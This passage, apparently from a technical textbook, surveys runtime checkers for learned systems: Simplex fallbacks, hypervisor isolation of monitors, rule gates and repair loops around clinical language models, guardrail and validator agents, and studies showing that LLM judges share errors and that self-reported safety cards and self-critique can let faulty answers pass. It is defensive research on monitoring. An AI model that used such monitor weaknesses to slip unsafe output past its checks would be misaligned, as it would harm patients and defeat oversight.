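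Phan and colleagues solve this with contracts, in which each component states what it guarantees and what it assumes about the others. Engineers then prove that every assumption matches a guarantee. In the rover, the steering component's backup controller, unlike its advanced one, guarantees that the return trip will not use more energy than the outward trip. So when the planner switches to its backup, the steering component has to switch as well.

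Fallbacks can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft with separate systems for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace. Diving to avoid a mid-air collision may be fatal near the ground. One design deals with the most critical danger first, as a pilot would, and accepts that the aircraft may enter forbidden airspace while it climbs. An integrated system can search for a manoeuvre that avoids all the dangers, but takes much more time and money to develop.

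The same problem arises when the components are learned. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue that strong results for one model do not show that the whole machine behaves correctly, because information and assumptions can get lost between components. They propose a Simplex layer beneath the entire system, with explicit contracts between its parts. The paper is a research agenda and reports no trial of the complete design, but the rover example is enough to justify the concern.

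### Isolating the checker

All these proofs assume the checker runs as written. If it shares a computer with the learned model, a fault in the model's software could overwrite the checker's memory, use up its processing time or stop it. Sha therefore requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always finishes on time.

Neural networks make this harder, as Nesti and colleagues explain. They typically run on Linux with large software libraries that were not written to safety standards and give attackers many ways in. Graphics processors speed them up on average but make their timing less predictable. A checker in the same environment would have all these problems.

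Nesti and colleagues divide a single chip between two virtual machines. One runs Linux and the neural network, and the other runs a small real-time operating system with the safety monitor, the backup controller and the code that reads the sensors and drives the motor. A hypervisor, a thin layer of software beneath both, separates their memory and processing time. The network receives the pendulum's state and returns a command, but it has no direct access to the hardware, so the protected side controls what reaches the motor.

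Over 10,000 samples, the round trip through the neural network took between 0.3 and 3.98 milliseconds. The control cycle is 4 milliseconds long, so the slowest response arrived about 24 microseconds before the deadline. If a response is late, the monitor can detect that no fresh command has arrived and switch to the backup, but it could not do this reliably if the same delay held it up too.

Two virtual machines on one chip still share a power supply and a hypervisor, so a failure in either can disable both the model and its checker. Separate processors remove some of these common causes, but they add weight, take up space and use more power, which may be too much for a small drone. Designers can also connect the actuators so that they apply the fallback by themselves if the checker's signal stops. This works for a car's brakes, but an insulin pump would also need an alarm, because its fallback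 is safe for only a few hours.

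## Checking a clinical language model's output against rules

The checkers for cars and insulin pumps test numbers, such as a gap in metres or a predicted glucose level. A clinical language model produces sentences, and no formula can show that a sentence contains sound medical advice. Designers address this in two ways. In a *rule-checked* system, the model writes the advice and rules test it before anyone acts on it. In a *rule-decided* system, a rule engine makes the clinical decision, and the model only gathers the facts used by the rules and explains the result.

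### Letting the rules decide

*LLM-Mediated Smart Tele-Primary Care for Rural Older Adults* (Pinto-Mangones, Rivera-Julio and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for families in Córdoba, Colombia, who look after older relatives with respiratory infections. A caregiver describes the symptoms in ordinary language, preferably over WhatsApp or a web form. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo turns the description into a standard set of fields. A rule engine then assigns a risk level, and a nurse or doctor reviews the case.

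| Risk | Criteria (any one is enough for high or moderate) | Action |
|---|---|---|
| High | Oxygen saturation below 92%, severe breathlessness, confusion, chest pain, at least 28 breaths a minute, or caregiver concern of 8 or more out of 10 | Urgent consultation or referral |
| Moderate | Saturation of 92–94%, mild breathlessness, fever for two days or more, another chronic illness, or caregiver concern of 4 or more | Priority teleconsultation |
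| Low | None of the above | Advice, and follow-up within 24 to 48 hours |

The same facts always give the same risk level, and an auditor can see which threshold decided it. Nothing the caregiver or the model writes can change the thresholds. But the system can handle only problems that someone has written rules for, and it uses only facts that have a field on the form. For example, the methotrexate patient's new cough would affect the decision only if the form had a field for it.

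The model also has more influence than the design implies. If a caregiver writes that her father is "breathing strangely", the model has to record his breathlessness as absent, mild or severe, and that choice can determine whether he needs urgent care. The model's explanations also need a separate check, because a system prompt can instruct it not to diagnose or recommend drugs but can't verify that it complies.

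Pinto-Mangones and colleagues tested the rules, without a language model, on 60 synthetic cases, and 56 received the expected risk level. The same function produced both the expected level and the system's answer, so the two could differ only in the nine cases with no oxygen reading. In four of those, the system raised the risk by one level, as it does when a patient with no reading is 75 or older, has another illness or has a worried caregiver. Under this rule, a healthy 72-year-old with a mild cough, a calm caregiver and no oximeter counts as low risk even if her oxygen saturation is 90%. A system with this architecture already supports consultations in the region, although Pinto-Mangones and colleagues write that the thresholds need clinical review before any real use.

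There is better evidence that rules apply a guideline more reliably than a small language model does. In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a model extracted the facts from a patient's record, ordinary code chose the treatment path, and the model wrote up the result. On one set of guideline cases, Qwen3-8B reached the reference conclusion 96.3% of the time with this method, compared with 83.7% for the best method in which the model applied the guideline itself. On another set, the advantage was under half a percentage point because the guideline often allowed several options.

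Extracting the facts was much harder. In 1,000 lung cancer cases, code calculated each tumour's stage from the details that Qwen3-8B had found in the record. The stage exactly matched the reference in only about 30% of the Chinese versions and 32% of the English ones, compared with 2% to 3% when the model did the staging alone. Even without errors of its own, the code couldn't recover details that the model had missed, such as a lymph node.

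Rule checks can also depend on facts extracted by a language model. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) had two trainee clinical psychologists settle four rules for mental-health chatbot replies. One requires a crisis resource, such as a helpline number, when a conversation concerns self-harm. The researchers proved seven properties of the rules and checked all 393,216 valid combinations of the sixteen facts the rules use. A language model supplies fifteen of those facts, and the system assumes the worst case for any it cannot determine. The system raised false alarms on 39 of the 81 exchanges that, by the clinicians' labels, did not break the crisis rule.

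Lyu and colleagues later revised the rules and reworded their questions to the model. On 500 borderline prompts, the layer then blocked 16% of replies, up from 6%, mostly because the new wording changed the extracted facts. Only 56 of the 500 replies passed unaltered, and they conclude that the layer is not ready for users.

### Five gates around a clinical model

The largest of these tests of a rule-checked system comes from Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026), in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, a preprint from August. Along with each answer, the model must fill in a *safety card* with seven fields. These include its confidence, any missing information, the patient identifier it used with software tools, and the type of action, on a scale from A0 to A7. General education is A2, a treatment recommendation is A6 and a diagnosis is A7. Fifteen fixed rules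 then apply to the answer, the card and the context. All but one, which limits the number of repairs, belong to five gates:

- The *schema gate* checks that the card is valid JSON, a standard text format for data, and has all seven fields.
- The *authority gate* stops treatment recommendations and diagnoses from going to patients. It also searches the answer for doses, prescribing language or firm diagnoses that don't match the declared action. If the model recommends escalation, the answer must contain one of 14 phrases about seeking care.
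- The *completeness gate* refuses a treatment recommendation or diagnosis if the card lists missing information. It has further rules for low confidence, contradictory inputs and outdated data.
- The *tool gate* checks that any tool call used the right patient's identifier. It also requires treatment recommendations and diagnoses to rest on at least one source that a tool has verified.
- The *consistency gate* compares the model's behaviour on two versions of a scenario. If the altered version leaves out information, for instance, the model must not become more specific.

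The consistency gate works only where a second version exists. A live system would therefore have to create one and run the model again.

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a missed blood pressure tablet. The model outputs an instruction to take 20 mg of lisinopril now and labels the answer A2 (general education).

1. The card is valid, but the authority gate finds a dose in an answer labelled as education. The verdict is "repair", and the layer sends the model an instruction based on the broken rule.
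2. The model keeps the dose and changes the label to A6. The label is now accurate, but treatment recommendations may not go to patients, so the gate refuses the answer again.
3. On its second and last attempt, the model removes the dose, gives general information about missed tablets and suggests calling a pharmacist. The answer passes and the patient sees it.

If the last attempt had failed, the verdict would have become "escalate", and the patient would have seen a fixed message such as "Please consult your healthcare provider". A wrong patient identifier triggers an immediate block without any attempt at repair, because acting on the wrong patient may be irreversible. The loop of checking, correcting and rechecking is common in general-purpose software for language models. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in the package Guardrails AI.

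The safety card resembles the certificate in certified control, but it has no equivalent of the signed LiDAR readings because the model fills in the card itself. If the model fails to detect that a kidney test is missing, it will leave the missing-information field empty, and its answer will pass that rule. The search for doses and diagnoses depends less on the model's own reporting because it checks the text the patient would read.

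### What the gates achieved

Wu and colleagues tested five models on two sets of 200 scenarios each. One set was synthetic, with 25 scenarios for each of eight kinds of harm, such as missed emergencies and medication errors. The other came from hospital records. The team scored each configuration with and without a simulated handoff to a clinician. With the handoff, they replaced every answer the layer had refused with the fixed message before scoring. Without it, they scored the refused answer.

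With the handoff, at most 6% of the outputs that reached the user broke a rule, and at most 4% did in the main results. Without it, the rate in each model's best configuration ranged from 0% to almost 50%. The table gives the results on the synthetic set with ordinary repair.

| Model | Violations, no layer | Violations, with handoff | Violations, without handoff | Answers delivered, with handoff | Successful repairs |
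|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 3.0% | 79.5% | 21.5% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.5% | 1.0% | 34.5% | 65.5% | 95.5% |
| Meditron 7B | 24.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 88.5% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 95.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 6.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 87.5% |

Qwen's 3% looks almost as good as the stronger models' results, but the layer withheld nearly four in five of Qwen's answers. In practice, clinicians would have to handle those cases.

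A larger test used Llama 3.1 70B and 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites (Emory, Grady and Colorado). Violations fell from 24.9% with no layer to 2.4% with the layer but no handoff, and to 0.0% with both. With the handoff on, the system delivered 98% of the answers. Each encounter supplied four to five scenarios on average, so the results are less certain than the number of scenarios suggests.

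The fall from 24.9% to 2.4% probably overstates what repair achieved. Wu and colleagues also tested a configuration that blocks bad answers but never repairs them. With the handoff off, blocking doesn't change what the model wrote, so the violation rate should have stayed at 24.9%, but it was 8.7%. Some other difference between the configurations, perhaps in the prompts, must explain that part of the fall. Repair can therefore account for only the drop from 8.7% to 2.4%, which is still a useful reduction.

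### Why malformed answers stayed broken

Qwen's main problem on the synthetic set was producing a valid card. With no layer, it broke the schema rule 88 times in 200 scenarios, by producing invalid JSON or leaving out fields. Repair succeeded in only about 5 of 103 attempts. The repair step needs a readable card to tell the model specifically what to change, such as when the card says "general education" but the answer contains a dose. When the program can't read the card, the model has to try the same format again without specific instructions.

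Prompts that guided Qwen back to the required format raised the share of its answers that were delivered from 21.5% to 51.5% and cut its violations without the handoff from 79.5% to 49.5%. But Qwen also had weaknesses other than formatting. On the scenarios from hospital records, it broke authority rules far more often than the schema rule, and repair still succeeded less than 10% of the time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a model's repair rate predicts how often it will break rules without a handoff, but the results for Llama 8B contradict this. Llama's repairs succeeded as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, but its violation rate without the handoff was 34.5%, compared with zero for Sonnet. The layer attempted only 22 repairs on Llama's answers and blocked 69 others outright. Only the rule against using another patient's identifier leads directly to a block, so about a third of Llama's answers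 apparently failed that check. The figures don't show whether the model used the wrong patient's record or just filled in the field incorrectly.

### A physician reads the answers

A violation rate measures how often answers broke the fifteen rules. To assess the answers' quality, Wu and colleagues asked an emergency physician to review 50 outputs from the 70B model with repair. The physician saw the patient's details, the task and the final output, but not the layer's verdict.

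Of the 30 answers the layer had allowed, the physician rated five as potentially harmful, two of them at catastrophic severity. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological condition and an inappropriate drug recommendation. The rules could not have caught these errors because each answer had the right form and stayed within its permitted role.

Five in 30 is 16.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 7.3% to 33.6%. If the sample was typical, about 480 of the roughly 2,876 allowed answers in the hospital test were potentially harmful, with an interval of about 210 to 970. The layer intercepted about 59. The exact rate is uncertain because it rests on one reviewer's opinion, and a second physician might have disagreed about several cases. But even the lower bound of 7.3% is far above the 0.0% in the headline result.

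The physician rated none of the 20 intercepted outputs as harmful and said that all 20 lacked critical information. Both findings were almost inevitable because the physician read the fixed message, not the model's original answer. The message would also have made the blinding ineffective for these cases. Nobody judged the blocked answers, so the study does not show how many were dangerous and how many were false alarms, and therefore gives no estimate of coverage. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails (2026)*, a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, scores such refusals more strictly, giving zero for clinical guidance to a block that offers nothing else.

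The 0.0% violation rate is largely a result of how the study measured it. The gates replace answers that break the rules with a message that breaks none of them, and the study then scores the output against the same rules. A rate near zero is therefore good evidence that the layer enforces its rules, but much weaker evidence that it reduces harm. The small rates that remained for some models may come from three consistency rules that flag an answer for review without stopping it.

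An experiment in the same paper shows that a model's violation rate can be a poor measure of its clinical quality. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 8B on 1,920 safety examples, and its violation rate without the layer rose from 12.7% to 51.0% on one benchmark. They attribute the rise to broken formatting and report that the model's clinical reasoning was intact. Training on another 400 examples of the format reduced the rate to 4.7%.

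HealthBench Hard is a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations with its own grading criteria. With the layer on, Llama 8B again had no violations reach the user, before or after fine-tuning, but its quality scores were only between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1. Wu and colleagues reasonably attribute the low scores to the small model, but the violation count alone did not reveal the poor quality.

### Choosing the model or adding the rules

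Wu and colleagues argue that the choice of base model matters more than the rules. With no layer, the violation rates of the best and worst models differed by 58.5 percentage points on both sets of scenarios. Without the handoff, the layer never reduced a model's violation rate by more than 36.5 points, so their conclusion holds for a system that works alone. It doesn't hold with the handoff, because the layer then cut Llama 8B's violation rate on the hospital-record scenarios from 72.5% to 1.0%, which is more than the gap between any two models. The layer did this by withholding about a third of the answers.

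For a hospital with few clinicians to spare, the better model is the first thing to pay for, because Gemma 4 with no layer broke the rules less often than Qwen did with the layer and no handoff. The choice of model may matter even more than these figures suggest, because the errors the physician found were in reasoning, which rules about format and authority do nothing to improve. A more capable model probably makes fewer of these errors, but the study did not test this, since the physician reviewed answers from only one model.

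Part of the difference between models comes from how well they fill in a form. Meditron had no schema violations, but only because a separate program extracted its safety cards after the model had failed to produce them reliably. A team with a weak model could remove many violations the same way without improving the model's medical advice.

The models are also old. Meditron 7B dates from 2023, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025. Only Gemma 4 came out in 2026, and it is a small model. Later studies also used old or small models. Lyu and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, from 2024. Lu and colleagues ran models of seven or eight billion parameters, and used the far stronger GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to help write the rule code, which they then tested and reviewed.

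Current frontier models would probably produce valid cards almost every time, so the repair problem should largely disappear. The number of harmful answers that would still pass the gates is harder to guess. Estimating it would take a larger physician review of a current model, with at least two reviewers who see the intercepted answers in their original form.

### Drug names in safety reports

Rules work better when they can compare the output with a source. In pharmacovigilance, the monitoring of medicines for side effects after they go on sale, drug companies receive reports of suspected reactions in many languages. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to turn Japanese reports into English narratives. They used data from the drug company GSK, which funded the work.

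The main rule looks up every drug name in the Japanese report and the English text, using dictionaries that link brand names to generic ones. If a drug appears in only one of the two, the report goes for correction. In a sample of 20 cases, the rule caught every drug name the model had invented. The check uses the original report to determine which drugs the model should have mentioned, so it doesn't rely on the model's account of its own work.

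The rule missed a misspelled drug name if the model had spelled the same name correctly in another sentence, because the correct spelling satisfied the comparison. The rule also checked only whether names were present, so a translation that named the right two drugs but attributed the reaction to the wrong one would pass.

Experts judged only 73 of the 210 translations to be clinically accurate, and 34 contained a wrong dose. These were small models from before mid-2024, and current ones translate far better. But as in the physician's review, the rule did its own job well, and most of the errors were of kinds it did not check.

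MEDIC, an online pharmacy system, applies hard rules before it generates any text. According to *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, it does not suggest directions for a prescription if an essential part of them is missing or has more than one value.

Hakim and colleagues also tried to catch the remaining errors by measuring how uncertain the model was about each word. Clinically accurate translations tended to have higher average uncertainty than bad ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected. A reviewer who checked the translations with the highest averages would therefore have tended to pick the better ones.

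## Using a second model as the validator

The emergency physician who did the review for Wu and colleagues found a misread laboratory result and a missed neurological condition in answers that had passed every rule. Catching such errors takes some understanding of the case, which nobody knows how to write as a fixed rule. Designers therefore add a validation agent, a second model that checks the first one's output. In the methotrexate example, it could read the patient's message, link her dry cough and breathlessness to the drug, and stop the renewal. It could also miss the link for the same reason the first model did.

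Validation agents mostly take four forms, which differ in what they receive and what they may do.

| Form | What it receives | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | One proposed answer, usually with the conversation so far | Approve the answer, rewrite it or send it back |
| Voting panel | The same case, given separately to several models | Accept or reject by majority |
| Chain of reviewers | The case and the opinions of earlier reviewers | Settle the case or pass it up, sometimes to a person |
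| Trajectory validator | A planned path and data about the road | Allow the path or block it |

### A guardrail agent in simulated consultations

AMIE is Google's conversational system for medical diagnosis. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) introduces g-AMIE, a version that interviews patients but must leave any individual diagnosis or treatment advice to a physician. The interviewing model's instructions already forbid it from giving either. But worried patients often press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may give them one.

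A separate guardrail agent reads every reply before the patient does. Its prompt defines individual medical advice and gives many examples, and the developers tuned it on conversations that medical students had labelled. If the agent detects advice, it rewrites the reply. It has at most three attempts per turn so that the patient doesn't wait too long.

Patient actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians had to avoid giving advice. Independent physicians judged that g-AMIE avoided it in 90.0% of consultations, the nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 91.7%, and the primary care physicians in 71.7%. g-AMIE also covered 64.2% of the warning symptoms that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the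 two groups of clinicians.

Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates the clinicians, who were working under an unfamiliar restriction. The guardrail agent is better judged by the six of g-AMIE's 60 consultations that still contained advice despite the instructions and the agent's checks. The trial didn't test g-AMIE without the guardrail agent, so it can't show how many other lapses the agent prevented. The whole system ran on one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the guardrail agent could easily miss the same problems as the interviewing agent.

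The guardrail agent's task was also fairly narrow. It had to recognise advice, which people can define and illustrate, but not judge whether the advice was correct.

### Learned checks in a mental-health trial

Woebot is a chatbot that guides people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, randomly assigned 160 American adults to use either a version with a language model or a rules-based version for two weeks. In the language-model version, the checks worked on both sides of the model:

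1. A classifier screened each message for signs that the user intended to harm themselves or someone else. If it found any, the message never reached the language model, and the app offered a list of helplines.
2. A second learned classifier redirected messages that were off topic, including attempts to override the model's instructions.
3. Microsoft's content filter screened the prompt and the reply for hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content.
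4. Fixed rules checked the format of the reply and searched it for banned words.

After the trial, the study team reviewed all 2,207 generated replies and found none that gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. This doesn't rule out rare failures. If no failure occurs in $n$ independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. Here that is about one reply in 740, and the limit should be somewhat higher because the replies involved only 81 people and so aren't fully independent.

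The reviewers worked on the study for Woebot's developer. The trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a current plan, so it provides little evidence about the users for whom a missed message would be most dangerous. It also provides no measure of the checks' coverage, because no group used the language model without them.

A reply can pass the checks and still be undesirable. In one case, a user wrote only that they felt hungover, and the chatbot answered that this "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The study team called the reply undesirable but counted it as a pass because it broke none of the predefined rules.

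### Chains of reviewers

*Polaris* (2024) describes an early multi-agent voice system for talking to patients. One language model led the conversation while specialist models supplied information on topics such as laboratory results. The paper reports that the system came close to US-licensed nurses on medical safety and bedside manner, and surpassed them on some measures. The specialists mainly supported the leading model, a weaker role than being able to stop it.

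*Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) gives its reviewers more authority. Language models play nurses, physicians and specialists in a three-tier hierarchy. Each reviewer returns a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. One recommendation to escalate is enough to send the case to the next tier, which can return it with feedback. A final model reads all the opinions and discussions and makes the decision.

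Kim, Jeong and colleagues report that the hierarchy beat the alternatives on four of five healthcare safety benchmarks. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on a medical triage test, compared with 57.1% for the next best methods. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, it scored 92.0% against 91.3%, a difference well within the reported variation of about two points. A simple majority vote scored 85.2% on SafetyBench, below the 90.8% for one model with a plain prompt.

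These scores measure patient safety only indirectly. The triage test measures whether a model allocates scarce care according to a specified ethical preference. Language models graded the answers on two of the other benchmarks, so an error that the graders and reviewers shared would not have lowered the scores.

In tests of individual tiers, removing the lowest-tier reviewers reduced safety the most, and putting the strongest model in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using it everywhere. This is probably because a dangerous case reaches a higher tier only if a lower one escalates it. A hospital that saves money by using a cheap model in the lowest tier may therefore lose much of the benefit of an expensive model in a higher one. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised triage accuracy from 40% to 60%, so the models had left many mistakes for people to correct.

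ARPA-H, the US government's agency for ambitious health research, is funding a design that relies less on language models to make decisions. The award, *Safety-First Autonomous Cardiovascular Care*, is for a "hybrid deterministic-agentic architecture". The team will build it on a clinical decision engine that draws on medical evidence. Patients will talk to language models, and the system will adjust its questions to those most likely to help with the diagnosis. The design resembles the systems for respiratory infections and cancer guidelines in which rules make the decisions.

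### How well a critic separates good answers from bad

A critic usually gives each answer a score for how suspicious it is, and the designers choose the score above which it blocks. A lower threshold increases coverage but also causes more false alarms. The *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. If $s_{\text{bad}}$ and $s_{\text{good}}$ are the scores of a randomly chosen bad answer and a randomly chosen good one, then, leaving ties aside,

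$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{bad}} > s_{\text{good}}).$$

A perfect critic has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5. A learned critic that Wu and colleagues tested reached only 0.632, so given one good answer and one bad one, it would rank them correctly about 63% of the time. If the scores for good and bad answers followed bell curves of equal width, this critic would have to block about 64% of the good answers to catch 80% of the bad ones.

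*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) tested whether language models could tell complete chatbot answers from incomplete ones, using clinicians' judgements as the standard. On HealthBench, the models' AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, which is too low even for choosing which answers a doctor should read first.

Language models can also be poor at enforcing rules that ordinary code handles easily. In *VerAct*, Nguyen tested agents that had to respect medication limits, financial thresholds and required steps. Performance fell by 41% when language models verified their own actions. Confusion about time accounted for 62.9% of the problems and arithmetic for another 33.5%. Nguyen then had the model propose actions and used a symbolic checker, a program that applies explicit rules, to verify them. In 28,080 episodes with four language models, this design completed 80.1% of tasks and never violated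 a constraint. Guardrails made of generated code succeeded only 15.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence against using language models for dates and sums. A program can check whether seven days have passed since the last methotrexate dose by subtracting dates, without a model's judgment. The absence of violations is less remarkable, because a correct checker that must approve every action guarantees it. The 80.1% success rate is more informative, since it shows that the agents could still work under the checker. The results don't apply to the cough, because no constraint in the system could express it.

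Self-checking sometimes works. Dantas describes a study in which a language model criticised plans and had them revised. It found up to 90% of the faults, raised no false alarms, and settled 96.5% of the sequences within three rounds. But Dantas warns that a model can justify its own unsafe plan when asked to criticise it. According to *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), the wider literature shows that a model's feedback on itself rarely repairs errors in reasoning, and that reliable improvement generally needs outside information.

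A critic's score also depends on which model's errors it is checking. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that verifiers detect errors more easily in answers from weaker models. A hospital that upgrades its clinical model may therefore get fewer errors, but its validator may miss a larger share of them. The hospital has to measure the validator's coverage again on the new model's mistakes.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

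Agreement between two language models can be weaker evidence than agreement between two doctors who diagnose a patient independently, because the models may have learned the same mistake from similar data. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives an example with one model that accepts 10% of false claims and another that accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims. If the weaker model makes all the same errors as the better one, both accept 5%, ten times as many, even though each model's own error rate is unchanged.

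Engineers encountered this problem long before language models. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 independently developed versions of a program each ran a million tests. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which applies the result to clinicians and language models, notes that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some inputs are harder than others and cause even independently developed programs to fail.

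*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another set, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies, so the problem may grow as models improve.

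Panels suffer from the same overlap. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. To express the overlap as a number of independent votes, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. However many similar judges joined it, it could never be worth more than about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member alone on 71.8%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

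Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people, and deliberately included many sentences that people were divided on. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on a quite different task, choosing the better of two responses, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

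Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often all the models in a large group fail on the same problem. All 67 models, from 21 providers, gave a wrong answer on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have produced the right one. The problems came from a benchmark that strong models had nearly mastered, so a few of the 17 may reflect faulty answer keys instead of shared mistakes. On graduate science questions without multiple-choice options, the models Chen tested all failed together 12.7% of the time. A validator has a slightly easier job than a voter, since it may reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

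*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four panels of three models each on 200 radiology questions. On average, the panels were slightly less accurate than their best members and made slightly more high-risk errors. When the models had no reference material, all three in a panel chose the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions. A validator that approved every unanimous answer would have let these errors through.

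Asking one model several times gives even less independence. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, had the small model Qwen3-8B answer each question from a medical examination eight times. The eight answers were unanimous on 746 questions but wrong on 100 of those, so an alarm based on disagreement would have missed all 100 errors.

### What reduces the overlap

Buying the validator from a different company helps less than one might hope, as the measurements below show. Gorbett and colleagues used two types of probe, which are small classifiers that assess a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

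| Measurement | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen: error correlation, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 |
| Chen: error correlation, harder questions | 0.402 | 0.380 |
| Gorbett: error correlation, first probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett: both accept a false claim, first probe type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Gorbett: error correlation, second probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gorbett: both accept a false claim, second probe type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

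Mixing model families lowered the correlation every time, but the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, and with one type of probe it rose slightly. That share depends on each model's accuracy as well as on the correlation, so a less accurate validator chosen for diversity can cancel the gain. A designer should look first for an accurate validator and treat a different developer as a modest added benefit.

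Better information has a larger effect. Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a short explanation, written by clinicians, that supported the right answer to each radiology question. High-risk errors fell from 12.0% to 2.6%. The clinicians knew the answers when they wrote the explanations, so this is the most that evidence could do. Passages that software retrieved from a radiology reference site reduced the rate only to 9.6%. The models answered questions rather than checking another model's answers, but a validator given only the information the first model had will probably lack the same facts.

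Wang and colleagues tried to break false agreement by retrieving documents that might support other answers after a unanimous vote, then asking the model to reconsider. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time, depending on the test, and right ones 3.3% to 5.5%. An answer that changed was therefore more likely to have been wrong, but most wrong answers did not change. They also built a score from the system's log of how each agreement formed, including how the votes shifted between rounds and whether new searches kept returning the same documents. The score reached an AUROC of 0.696 for separating right from wrong agreement, while the final vote alone reached 0.512, hardly better than guessing.

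Pairing a model with a different kind of checker is more promising. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) tested five layers, including fixed rules and language models, that screened the actions of AI agents. Only two of the 560 cases that called for a block got past all five layers. The study attributes this partly to rules and language models failing for different reasons. That conclusion rests mainly on one set of text-matching rules, and other kinds of rules remain untested. The explanation is still plausible, because a program that looks up every drug name is not trained and so shares no training data with the model it checks.

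None of these figures gives the overlap for a particular clinic. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) estimates the risk of several clinical judges failing together, but has to take the correlation between them from general studies. It supports a worst-case correlation of 0.6 by citing the finding that models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, but that agreement rate is not a correlation. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* proposes that each site measure the overlap between its clinicians and its model on its own cases before adopting the model. A site should also measure the overlap between two models on its own cases before using one to validate the other.

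That measurement normally needs experts to label which answers are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues partly replace this labeling by giving both models a claim and its opposite. If each model accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", they have certainly shared an error, even if nobody knows which claim is true. A hospital could ask its validators whether a dose is safe for a patient and, separately, whether it is unsafe. In the experiments on written answers, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't catch an error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors doesn't show that the models are independent.

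### Waymo's validation layer and the end-to-end dispute

Waymo relies on a learned validator in cars with no driver to take over. It describes this onboard layer as a "separate, AI-based safety system" that monitors every trajectory the driving model proposes. The layer checks each path against physical limits and traffic laws, using techniques that include reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

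Waymo also has an AI model called the Critic, which looks for poor driving in simulations and in records of past trips. Engineers use what it finds to improve the driving model. Unlike a trajectory validator, which has to decide before the car moves, the Critic can run slowly. Waymo considers models that interpret images and language too slow for real-time control, and uses them to supply hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand.

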